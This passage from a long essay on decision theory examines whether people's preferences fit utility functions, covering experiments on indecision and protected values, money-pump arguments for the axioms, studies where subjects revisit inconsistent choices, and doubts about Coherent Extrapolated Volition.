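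It is harder to tell whether people decline to rank options because of a gap in their preferences or because choosing takes effort. In another of Nielsen and Rigotti's experiments, 200 people compared gambles whose payments contained unknown amounts, sometimes inside long sums, and 76 per cent said at least once that they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign that people use the answer sensibly, but many of these participants may have given it only because they didn't know the amounts or lacked the patience to do the arithmetic.

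*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) offers one such explanation that doesn't require gaps in people's preferences. Comparing two options is harder when they differ in many respects but are close in overall value. People then take longer, doubt themselves more and make more errors. The same pattern of errors appeared in an experiment where the payments gave each question a correct answer, so incomplete preferences can't explain all of the difficulty. This difficulty could partly explain the gaps that Nielsen and Rigotti found in preferences between very different gambles. Dohmen and Gerasimou likewise found that people mostly put off choosing when the lotteries were complicated or neither was plainly better.

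Difficulty is also hard to measure separately. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) shows that how randomly people choose and how confident they say they are correspond to different ways of ranking problems by difficulty. Researchers could instead make the comparison easier, for example by doing the arithmetic for people and giving them more time. If people still declined to rank the options, even after one was slightly improved, this would be hard to attribute to the effort of comparing them.

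In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish indifference from a gap in moral choices. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag is indifferent, with no reason to favour either. Someone deciding whether to save their mother or 1,000 strangers may face a gap, because they have powerful reasons on both sides. If a researcher forces an answer in both cases, indifference and a gap can look the same. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

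They also note that people can decline to rank two options without having a gap in their preferences. Suppose someone wants kidneys to be allocated by a rule that doesn't disadvantage one ethnic group. That person may be unable to say which of two patients should get a kidney until they know how the rule treats everyone else, even if they have a complete ranking of rules.

### How the Dutch compare lives

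*Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) reports a survey of 2,050 Dutch adults about their income, health and social relations, which matter more to most people than gambles, headsets or typing tasks. Each person compared their present life with an imaginary one in which they had perfect health and social relations but less money. Depending on the answer, the survey then raised or lowered the imaginary income, for up to ten rounds, to find the income at which the two lives would be equally good. Economists call this the equivalent income.

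Respondents could also answer "I don't know", which ended the questions, and 26 per cent did. They took longer over this answer than over others, and people in worse health were more likely to give it, perhaps because perfect health was further from their experience. This suggests that many were trying to make the comparison. But people who found the questions unclear were also more likely to give this answer. And respondents were asked which life they would choose "without a doubt", so some may have had a preference they weren't certain of.

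Burone and Decancq then examined what happens when a government wants to rank everyone by wellbeing anyway. Suppose Anna has €1,800 a month and poor health. She would accept the imaginary life with €900, but doesn't know whether she would accept it with €450. The survey stops, having established only that her equivalent income lies between zero and €900. To give her a single score, a government has to choose a weight α between 0 and 1:

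score = (1 − α) × lowest possible value + α × highest possible value

Anna scores €0 if α is 0, €450 if it is 0.5 and €900 if it is 1. Burone and Decancq prove that any score meeting four conditions must have this form. One condition is that the two ends of the range trade off at the same fixed rate for everyone, but none of the conditions determines what that rate should be.

The choice of α greatly affects who counts as badly off. Of the tenth of respondents with the lowest scores when α was 0, only 42 per cent were still in the lowest tenth when it was 1, and about 11 per cent moved to the highest tenth. When α was 0, 65 per cent of the lowest tenth had answered "I don't know", and the group's average income was €1,606 a month, compared with €1,075 for the lowest tenth when α was 1. Using the low end of each range may therefore be a less cautious way to protect people in need than it seems.

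The survey's method exaggerates this effect. Anna's range starts at zero because the survey ended before reaching smaller amounts. If she had been asked about €50 a month, she might well have said she preferred her present life, which would have raised her lowest possible score. More questions would have narrowed many of the ranges, though not necessarily to a single score.

Even so, filling gaps clearly requires a value judgement here. No fact about Anna's preferences determines whether she should get help before someone who is certainly badly off. A government could avoid part of the judgement by leaving some people unranked. Burone and Decancq ranked about 88 per cent of pairs of respondents in the same order whichever α they used, so the government could concentrate on people who are badly off at both ends of their range.

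### Values people refuse to trade

Anna tried to compare two lives and couldn't, but other people refuse to make certain comparisons on principle. In *Protected Values* (1997), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied values that people say they would not trade for anything else, especially money. For example, someone might say that nobody should destroy a natural forest, however great the benefits.

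A person who would refuse any sum of money for the forest may rank the forest above every sum. Their preferences could then be complete, though they might violate continuity. A gap in the ranking is more likely when two protected values conflict, as when saving the forest would mean flooding a sacred burial ground.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues found in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000) that people can object to the act of comparing. Participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend a million dollars on saving a sick boy or on other hospital needs. They thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he went on to save the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for deliberating. Tetlock calls the first kind of choice a taboo trade-off and the second a tragic one. So a person who refuses to put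 a price on a life may still have a preference.

Some of these refusals weaken when people are questioned further or the trade is described differently. Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that people often gave up an absolute rule after thinking of counterexamples, and were more willing to make a trade when the harm was small or unlikely. Tetlock reported that some opponents of a market in human organs became less opposed when told that it was the only way to save certain lives and that the poor would get help to buy organs. These people may have overstated their refusal at first, or they may have been answering a different question once the market seemed to be about saving lives and not just making money.

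Other refusals become firmer when the offer improves. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something such as land or the right of return. Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence. They objected less when the other side also gave up something it held sacred. Raising the payment to find the price they would accept would have made agreement less likely.

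## Whether rationality requires a utility function

Someone who models people with utility functions can accept this evidence of gaps and refusals, but reply that rational people wouldn't have them. They would then be conceding that the assumption is a judgement about how people should value things, and claiming that the judgement is correct.

The representation theorems can't supply such a defence, because they show what follows from completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, not why anyone should satisfy them. AI safety researchers have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a course of action that is worse for them in some respect and better in none. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. Philosophers rely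 on money pumps instead. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, builds one for each axiom except continuity, where he comes close, but every money pump depends on assumptions that a critic could reject.

### Paying the dean

Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 who could have any of three contracts:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
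| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the first contract offers a higher rank for only slightly less pay. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. He starts with A. The dean takes a $20 bribe to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The academic now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

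If the academic knew in advance which swaps he would be offered, he could protect himself by reasoning backwards. He would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave him with A after paying three bribes. He prefers having C after paying one bribe, so he would refuse the second swap and keep C, which he likes better than A, the contract he started with.

Gustafsson's improved pump puts the payment first. The dean announces three offers, and will make each one only if the academic refuses the one before:

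1. Pay $20 to keep A and hear no more offers.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The academic would take C at the third offer. If he refused the second offer, he would therefore end up with C, and he prefers B, so he would accept the second. If he refused the first, he would therefore end up with B, and he would rather have A, even if it costs him $20. This time he pays because he looks ahead, although he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

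The academic might resolve to refuse every offer, but to keep this resolution he would have to turn down C at the third offer while preferring it to A. Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational, because the academic's preferences are supposed to reflect everything he cares about, including any value he puts on sticking to plans. If the academic instead changes his preferences so that he no longer prefers C to A, the dean can't exploit him, but only because his preferences are no longer cyclic. Gustafsson assumes, here and in his arguments for completeness and independence, that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still available.

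The academic could also describe the outcomes more finely, and say that "A for $20 when I could have had it free" is worse than simply having A for $20, and worse than B. He would then refuse to pay. Gustafsson answers that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, and that it isn't rational to care about this one. That is close to Broome's rule for describing outcomes, so the argument against circular preferences also needs a judgement about what people may reasonably care about. Many people hate paying for what they could have had free, but the academic who refuses to pay for this reason ends up with B when he could have had A.

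Gustafsson assumes that if some possible situation would force a person with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational in every situation, so it doesn't matter to him that nobody is likely to meet such a dean. Małecka's objection that avoiding a money pump is merely a benefit, which people may or may not want, therefore does not apply to this version of the argument. This version depends on the claim that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could keep for free, which few people would deny.

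Transitivity also covers indifference. Suppose a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three. There is no circle of preferences for the dean to exploit, but Gustafsson makes one out of gambles on the colour of a ball:

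| Gamble | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Second | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |
| Third | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |

She is indifferent between the outcomes of the first and second gambles if the ball is red or green, and prefers the first gamble's outcome if it is blue. So she should prefer the first gamble to the second. By the same reasoning, she should prefer the second to the third, and the third to the first. The argument assumes that one gamble is better than another if its outcome is at least as good in every case and better in one. This assumption is plausible but closely related to independence. Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity also assumes completeness, though his argument against circular preferences does not.

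The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels reject transitivity even for "better than". Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, thinks their view would probably leave people unable to reason about what to do. He suggests that some of the options in their examples may instead be incommensurate, which would preserve transitivity but violate completeness.

### The option already turned down

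Aumann thought that several of the axioms, including completeness, were inaccurate as descriptions of real life. He singled out completeness as "hard to accept even from a normative viewpoint". *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) quotes this remark with approval and gives the example of a patient choosing between a treatment that offers 20 years at 70 per cent quality of life and one that offers 15 years at 90 per cent. If she can't rank them, she is irrational under standard decision theory, which gives her no guidance. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) treats this as a reason to revise the theory.

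According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in demanding only that a person could fill the gaps in their preferences without breaking the other requirements of rationality. The patient meets this demand, since she could consistently put either treatment first. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) cites a result by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura that a person can extend their preferences to a complete and transitive ranking exactly when those preferences contain no circle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is preferred to the next. Gustafsson gives a money pump argument against such circles that doesn't assume completeness. This argument, one of his better ones, therefore supports Jeffrey's demand, at least for rankings, but gives the patient no reason to fill her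 gap.

To show that rationality requires completeness itself, he needs a money pump that exploits gaps in a person's preferences. The simplest one, which Thornley credits to Chang, uses three options. Suppose the person torn between law and poetry has an offer of a law job with a $1 bonus (A-plus). She has no preference between that offer and poetry (B), so she may swap it for poetry. She also has no preference between poetry and the law job without the bonus (A), so she may swap again. She has then given up the bonus and gained nothing in return.

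Unlike the academic, whose preferences forced him to pay, she can refuse either swap without going against her preferences. Thornley suggests that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up A-plus, she would then refuse A and keep B.

Thornley also shows that the rule never requires her to choose against a preference, if she knows what offers are coming and her strict preferences are transitive. Suppose she turns down X to choose between Y and Z. She would do this only if at least one of them was no worse than X. If the rule excludes Y because Y is worse than X, but she prefers Y to Z, then Z is also worse than X. Both options would then be worse than X, so she would not have turned X down.

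Gustafsson replies that once she holds B, the bonus is a sunk cost and should no longer affect her choice. If taking A at that point isn't a mistake, the mistake must have been the first swap, which could leave her worse off and couldn't get her anything she preferred. He concludes that a rational person avoids such steps, and then designs a pump for people who are this careful. Suppose she holds the law job without a bonus, and a broker has four offers, again making each only if she refuses the one before:

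1. Pay $1 to keep law and hear no more offers.
2. Pay $2 to keep law and hear no more offers.
3. Swap law for poetry.
4. Swap law for poetry with $1 less pay.

At the fourth offer she has no preference, so she might accept or refuse. At the third she should therefore take poetry, since refusing might leave her with the worse-paid version and couldn't get her anything she prefers to poetry. The second offer is then a choice between paying $2 for law and having poetry, and she might choose either. So at the first offer she should pay $1, because refusing might lead her to pay $2 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to law minus $1. She therefore pays for a job she could have kept for free.

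Thornley's rule also protects her from this pump. Once she has refused to pay $1, she won't pay $2, and once she has refused poetry, she won't take it for less pay. She can turn down the first offer knowing that she will end up with law or poetry at full pay. The disagreement is therefore about whether she may base her choices on past refusals. Gustafsson's principle is persuasive in the academic's case, because he would have to choose against his own preference to keep his resolution. It is much less persuasive here, because she has no preference to go against, and if she has to pick somehow, she may as well pick in a way that avoids a loss.

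*Choices without preferences* (2025) similarly explains people's tendencies to stick with what they have, and to let sunk costs influence them, as ways of choosing when preferences are incomplete. Psychologists usually classify these tendencies as errors.

Gustafsson has a better answer to the objection that finite minds can't hold a preference between every pair of options. He says a preference is a disposition to rank two options if you compare them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. But the person torn between law and poetry has compared them and still has no ranking.

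### Does the rule close the gaps?

If following Thornley's rule made her act as if her preferences were complete, a defender could say that a utility function fits her after all. This objection has some merit, because once she has given up A-plus for poetry, she will always refuse the law job without the bonus. Someone who started watching her then would conclude that she prefers poetry.

Petersen, who studies a similar rule, argues that this confuses what she did with what she had to do. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water. He also considers people who run into choices they hadn't foreseen. If their options fall into groups, and they can rank options within a group but not across groups, the best option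 in each group stays open to them however many choices they face.

A commenter on Petersen's post objects that the important question is how the agent behaves after choosing a plan, when it acts as though its preferences were complete. This may be the right concern for someone designing an AI system that should let people switch it off, which is why Petersen and his critics care about the question. But the objection doesn't help much with representing values, because the function that fits later choices depends on which offer came first. If the same person had started with poetry and a $1 bonus and swapped that for law, she would now refuse poetry without the bonus, and an observer would conclude that she prefers law.

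John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents*, argue that gaps in an agent's preferences can leave it worse off in another way. Suppose the two of them share a pizza and accept a swap only if both like it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth ranks anchovy last and Lorell ranks it first. Wentworth therefore vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If offers arrive at random, they can agree in advance that each will drop his veto with a certain probability. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these has a reason to fill them.

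The argument is relevant to individuals because a person with conflicting values is a bit like this pair. But it shows only that refusing every swap across a gap can leave someone worse off. Someone using Thornley's rule could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. And because Wentworth and Lorell fill the pair's gap by a random draw, the resulting ranking is little evidence of what either member of the pair values.

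### Caring about the spread of outcomes

In the early 1950s Paul Samuelson defended independence by contrasting gambles with ordinary goods. Butter is worth more if you also have bread, because you eat them together. But a coin can't land both heads and tails, so you never get both outcomes of a gamble, and one can't improve or spoil the other. If heads means a day at the coast, the day is no less attractive because tails would have meant helping a friend move house.

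The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks people may still care about features of the whole gamble, such as how bad its worst outcome is and how far apart the outcomes are. In her theory, getting nothing is equally bad in every gamble, but how much it counts against a gamble can depend on what else might happen. She adds a risk function, r, which turns the probability of the better outcome, p, into a weight. For a gamble with two outcomes:

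value = worse utility + r(p) × (better utility − worse utility)

If r(p) always equals p, this is expected utility. A cautious person's weights are lower. For example, suppose a woman's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2.75 for $3 million:

| Gamble | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 chance of $3 million | 1/3 | 0.92 |
| 2/3 chance of $1 million | 1/2 | 0.50 |
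| 1/3 chance of $3 million | 1/5 | 0.55 |

Someone might prefer a certain $1 million to a coin toss for $3 million, but prefer the chance of $3 million when the same one-third chance of getting nothing is added to both options. These preferences violate the independence axiom, as the common choices in the Allais paradox do.

Gustafsson shows how someone could use her preferences to take money from her. Suppose she has a ticket with a two-thirds chance of taking her to the coin toss for $3 million. A broker says that if she gets to the coin toss, he will offer to swap it for $1 million, unless she pays him $100 now not to. She knows she would accept the swap, so not paying would leave her with a two-thirds chance of $1 million. She likes that less than her original ticket, so she pays. She could have kept the ticket without paying by refusing both the $100 deal and the later swap.

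Her case differs from that of Homer's Ulysses, who also restricted his later choices, by having himself tied to the mast, and who most people think was wise to do so. The sirens would have changed what he wanted, whereas she expects her preferences to stay the same. She could answer that her situation will have changed, because by the time of the coin toss she will no longer face the one-third chance of never reaching it. That explains why she pays, but she still pays for something she already had. This pump is harder to dismiss than the one for completeness, because to avoid it she would have to choose against a preference. Anyone who thinks the spread of outcomes matters has to accept that caring about it can sometimes cost them money.

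Independence is also harder to defend if people may have gaps. Take again the person who judges jobs by pay and freedom, with a weight on pay anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. One job scores 10 for pay and 0 for freedom, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. Neither of the first two jobs beats the third at every weight, so the person prefers neither to it. But at every weight, a coin toss between the first two has an expected utility of 5 and the third job has a utility of 4, so the person prefers the coin toss. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, considers the principle that you should prefer one gamble to another only if some outcome of the first is preferable to some outcome of the second. Preferring the coin toss violates this principle. Lederman proves that when gaps are varied enough, the principle conflicts with independence, so someone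 with such gaps has to give up one of the two. A defender of completeness can count this against gaps, but it could equally be a reason to doubt independence.

### Values with absolute priority

Gustafsson illustrates a failure of continuity with someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death to get the second bar. This person would give up a fixed amount, such as half of the second bar, to remove any chance of death, however small. A seller could therefore collect the same payment for removing a tiny risk. Gustafsson describes this argument as only "almost" a money pump.

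Gustafsson concedes that this may be less clearly irrational than paying for nothing. The buyer does get rid of a risk of death. Someone who replies that a small enough risk is hardly worth removing already assumes much of what continuity requires.

A more serious problem for absolute priorities is that almost everything carries some risk. Suppose a person gives absolute priority to not killing anyone innocent. Driving to see a friend carries a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, so her priority implies that she should stay at home if that is even slightly safer for others. Her friendships would affect her choices only when two options carried exactly the same risk of killing someone. Few people who call a value absolute live like this, and Baron and Leshner found that many people became more willing to trade a protected value when the harm was unlikely.

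Some philosophers nevertheless defend giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophes. In 2021, Bartha and DesRoches formalized the precautionary principle, which tells governments to err on the side of caution, as a decision theory without continuity. Stefánsson objects that when harm comes in degrees, as it does in public health, the theory lets trivial differences in harm override everything else. This gives most people a good reason to respect continuity most of the time, but the reason depends on what their lives would be like if they didn't, and it doesn't show that violating continuity is always irrational.

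### What a successful argument would allow

If all four arguments worked, a rational person's preferences would fit a utility function, but an actual person's preferences still might not. Francene's holiday preferences would still be circular. We could conclude that she should correct them, but not that she had a utility function that her choices failed to express.

The arguments also wouldn't establish which ranking the patient should adopt. The academic can escape the dean by reversing any one of his three preferences, and whether contract A, B or C comes out on top depends on which one he reverses. All three rankings are transitive, so an economist who chooses one for him can't justify the choice by citing transitivity. Likewise, if rationality required the patient to rank 20 years at 70 per cent quality against 15 years at 90 per cent, she could comply by putting either first, so a hospital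 that ranked them for her would be making her decision rather than correcting her reasoning.

A requirement on one person doesn't give someone else permission to enforce it. If a witness contradicts herself, logic requires her to withdraw one of her statements, but the court clerk may not pick one and strike it out. A modeller sometimes has to fill a gap, for instance when a patient is unconscious and the doctors can't wait. The need to act then justifies filling it, together with whatever the doctors know about her values. When there is time, an adviser can show people where their preferences conflict and ask which one they would rather give up.

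## What people do when shown that their choices are inconsistent

A modeller could also defend correcting people's choices by showing that those people endorse the axioms. In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a similar test, in which a choice is rational for someone if they don't wish to change it after seeing it analysed.

### Savage changes his mind

Savage is the best-known person to have changed a choice in this way. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) describes how Allais put his two choices to Savage over lunch at the Paris conference in May 1952. Like many people, Savage chose A (a certain $1 million, in the dollar version) over B, and then D over C.

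Two years later he wrote that he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to those answers, but had found another way to look at the gambles. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

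If the ticket is 12 or higher, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. Each choice therefore matters only for tickets 1 to 11, where A is identical to C and B is identical to D. So Savage asked himself whether he would give up a sure $1 million for a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. He would not, so he kept A and switched from D to C, writing that he had "corrected an error."

Broome doubts that believing rationality requires an axiom is enough for someone to reason their way to satisfying it. Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage rearranged the outcomes and then consulted his own taste, rather than reasoning from such a belief. They conclude that people can sometimes reach consistency by reasoning as Savage did.

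But like the academic with three contracts, Savage had more than one way to become consistent. He could have kept D and switched from A to B, and he had only his taste to decide which answer to change. Presenting the gambles in a table also frames the choice by encouraging us to compare them one column at a time. This makes the certainty of A look like a coincidence, even though that certainty is what attracted most people to A. And Savage was not a typical subject, because he had written the theory he was defending.

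### Arguing with subjects

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, tried something similar on other people. He gave them choices designed to produce violations of expected utility theory, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. His work suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it. However, people discussing their choices face to face with an expert may agree with the expert out of politeness or embarrassment.

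In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave each of their subjects a written argument against the answers they had given to Allais's problem. Those who had violated independence read a case for obeying it, and the rest read Allais's case for violating it. Few people changed their answers, and violating independence remained the most common pattern. But the study had only 29 subjects, and the money was imaginary.

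Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment in 2024 with 147 people and real payments. At first 60 people violated independence, and 32 of them switched to obeying it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 switched to violating it after reading the case for doing so. The changes almost cancelled out, so 61 people violated independence at the end.

The results depend heavily on which arguments an experimenter offers. If Humphrey and Kruse had presented only Savage's argument, and only the people it persuaded had changed their answers, the share obeying independence would have risen from 59 to 81 per cent. With only Allais's argument, it would have fallen to 37 per cent. Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers than Allais's did, so deference to the experimenter probably isn't the whole explanation. Savage's argument was especially effective with people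 who violated independence in the less common direction, a pattern for which nobody has offered a good reason.

### Letting subjects pick the rules

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted to confront people with their own principles rather than an expert's. They asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they would like each of six rules to choose between gambles for them. Under transitivity, for example, anyone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. The other rules were independence, dominance (never take a plainly worse gamble), irrelevant alternatives (a third option shouldn't change your choice between the other two), branch independence (a close relative of independence) and consistency (make the same choice every time).

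About 85 per cent of people wanted each rule, even though they could have chosen for themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of every rule, such as one that picks C over A for someone who chose A over B and B over C. Only about 10 per cent wanted these, so people weren't simply agreeing to whatever the experimenters suggested.

The same people then chose between gambles that had produced violations in earlier experiments. Those who had picked a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not. This is direct evidence against the unstated premise in Friedman and Savage's argument, that people rarely act against principles they accept.

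Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each person the rule they had picked beside the choices that broke it. People could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The table gives the percentage of violations that ended in each way, leaving out a few that fit none of the columns:

| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78 | 2 | 19 |
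| Transitivity | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Independence | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Dominance | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| All six rules | 47 | 13 | 37 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, though they do not claim this of violations in general. Their case is good for violations of transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. For independence, people left the conflict unresolved more often than they resolved it in either direction. Some may just have been tired, since people left more conflicts unresolved towards the end of the session.

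A larger online experiment with 500 people further weakens the case for independence. People who had picked independence changed their choices to fit it in 31 per cent of violations and dropped it in 24 per cent. Those who had picked its opposite did almost the same, changing their choices in 31 per cent of violations and dropping the rule in 22 per cent. Many of them had probably misunderstood the rule, but their behaviour shows that people will change their choices to fit a rule without seeing any merit in it.

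The online subjects also took a test of whether they stop to check an answer that seems obvious. People with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop the axiom (36 against 17 per cent). People with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27 against 30 per cent). This is only a correlation, but it counts against the expectation that careful thinkers will come to accept the axiom.

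Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data in *Reconsidering mistakes*, adjusting for some people and rules contributing many more violations than others. They asked whether people changed their choices to fit a real rule more often than to fit its opposite. The difference was clear only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. They then ran an online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. On average, those who had picked and broken the rule corrected 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for its opposite. The effect was real but much smaller than in the laboratory. However, 51 per cent of people had picked the opposite rule, which suggests that many weren't paying close attention.

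Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why people don't correct violations of independence. People may reject the axiom, or they may find it too complicated to see that they have broken it. Both groups would count as rational on Gilboa's test, but only people who reject the axiom have given a modeller a reason not to apply it to them. If someone misunderstood the explanation, we can't tell whether they accept independence.

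### When people have a reason to break the rule

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that placing sensible rules next to absurd ones had made the sensible rules look better. They left out the absurd ones and called each rule a "choice assistant". They also used gambles that people might have a reason to choose inconsistently. One pair, with payoffs in euros, looks like this:

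| Gamble | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both gambles offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first offers a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second offers only a 38 per cent chance. The first is therefore better by the dominance rule. But in the last column, someone who took the first gamble gets nothing and sees that the second would have paid €30. A person who dreads this regret might take the second.

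The main experiment involved 237 people in Bonn and four rules: dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. The share of people who initially wanted each rule ranged from 40 to 83 per cent. Everyone could later revise their choices and their view of the rule, whether or not the two conflicted. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes even for transitivity. The two were about equally common only for dominance.

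This design may instead overstate how many people break the rule intentionally. It would count someone as an intentional violator if they declined the assistant because they like making their own decisions, broke the rule without noticing, and then couldn't be bothered to change anything. The true share of considered rejections is probably lower than 70 per cent.

The choice of gambles may explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. Bayle and colleagues note that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of transitivity, one gamble was so clearly better than the others that any violation was probably a lapse of attention. People readily correct lapses, and they also tend to correct themselves when they notice that they have answered the same question differently. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked people about imaginary retirement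 investments, showed them where their answers conflicted, and let them reconsider without stating an axiom. On average, people moved towards the answers that expected utility theory implies. People are much more likely to stand by a violation when it expresses something they care about, such as certainty or avoiding regret.

### The axiom nobody was offered

Neither Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment nor Herweg and colleagues' included completeness or continuity among its rules. Subjects had to choose a gamble every time, and Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their design can't even identify indifference. So the evidence that people endorse the axioms doesn't cover two of the four conditions for a utility function over gambles.

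Completeness would also be harder to test this way, because a person with a preferential gap has no conflicting choices for an experimenter to point out. An experimenter could instead find people who decline to rank two careers, confirm the gap with the small-improvement test, and ask whether they regard it as a fault. The participants could then choose between a rule that ranks the careers for them and one that leaves the careers unranked. If most people wanted the gap filled, a modeller would have some justification for helping them fill it, but not for deciding which career ranks higher.

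### Where reflection might end

An hour in a laboratory is a very short time to examine one's values, so a defender of utility functions could argue that people's idealised values would fit a single function even though their present values don't.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the hopeful version of this idea, in which a powerful AI aims at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, illustrates extrapolation with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who works out what a better-informed Fred would want gives him box B. The AI would repeatedly extrapolate the desires of all humanity in this way and build its utility function from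 those on which people converge.

Fred's case is easy because he has a fixed goal and one false belief. Yudkowsky's proposal needs much more agreement, and he limits it to wishes "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". This limit makes the proposal more cautious, but it also makes a single utility function harder to reach. Suppose that after all their reflection Ann ranks liberty above equality, Ben ranks equality above liberty, and both rank either above famine. Their shared rankings leave liberty and equality unranked. A multi-utility representation could describe this agreement, but to get a single function, somebody would have to decide how to weigh Ann's ranking against Ben's.

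*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about patterns on a grid. Their concerns seem to depend a lot on how they grew up, and it is unclear whether more knowledge would make those concerns more alike. It might, if both are pursuing something like status or mastery by different means.

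The same problem can arise within one person. Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. He had been inclined to accept it, but worries that there may be no single idealised version. Suppose the person torn between law and poetry spends a year working with lawyers and then a year among poets, while a copy of her does the same in reverse order. Both become better informed, but they might rank the careers differently. They might also disagree about which order better prepared them to judge, so asking them wouldn't settle whom to trust.

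Carlsmith also finds the view circular. If the right answer is whatever her idealised self would conclude, it is hard to say what that self is trying to get right while it deliberates. He also thinks the view makes people too passive, as if their values were already fixed and they only had to discover them. He accepts that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, as Fred does. Beyond that, he thinks people have to decide for themselves how much authority to give each imagined adviser or process of reflection. If so, a prediction of her idealised ranking can't replace her decision, because the ranking depends partly on what she decides.

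Carlsmith's doubts are strongest if different ways of reflecting lead people to different conclusions. Whether they do is partly an empirical question, which the existing experiments barely address. Dohmen and Gerasimou observed that subjects' choices became more consistent, which suggests that people settle on a ranking with practice, but not that they would have reached the same ranking by another route. Humphrey and Kruse's subjects moved in opposite directions after reading opposite arguments, but each read only one side.

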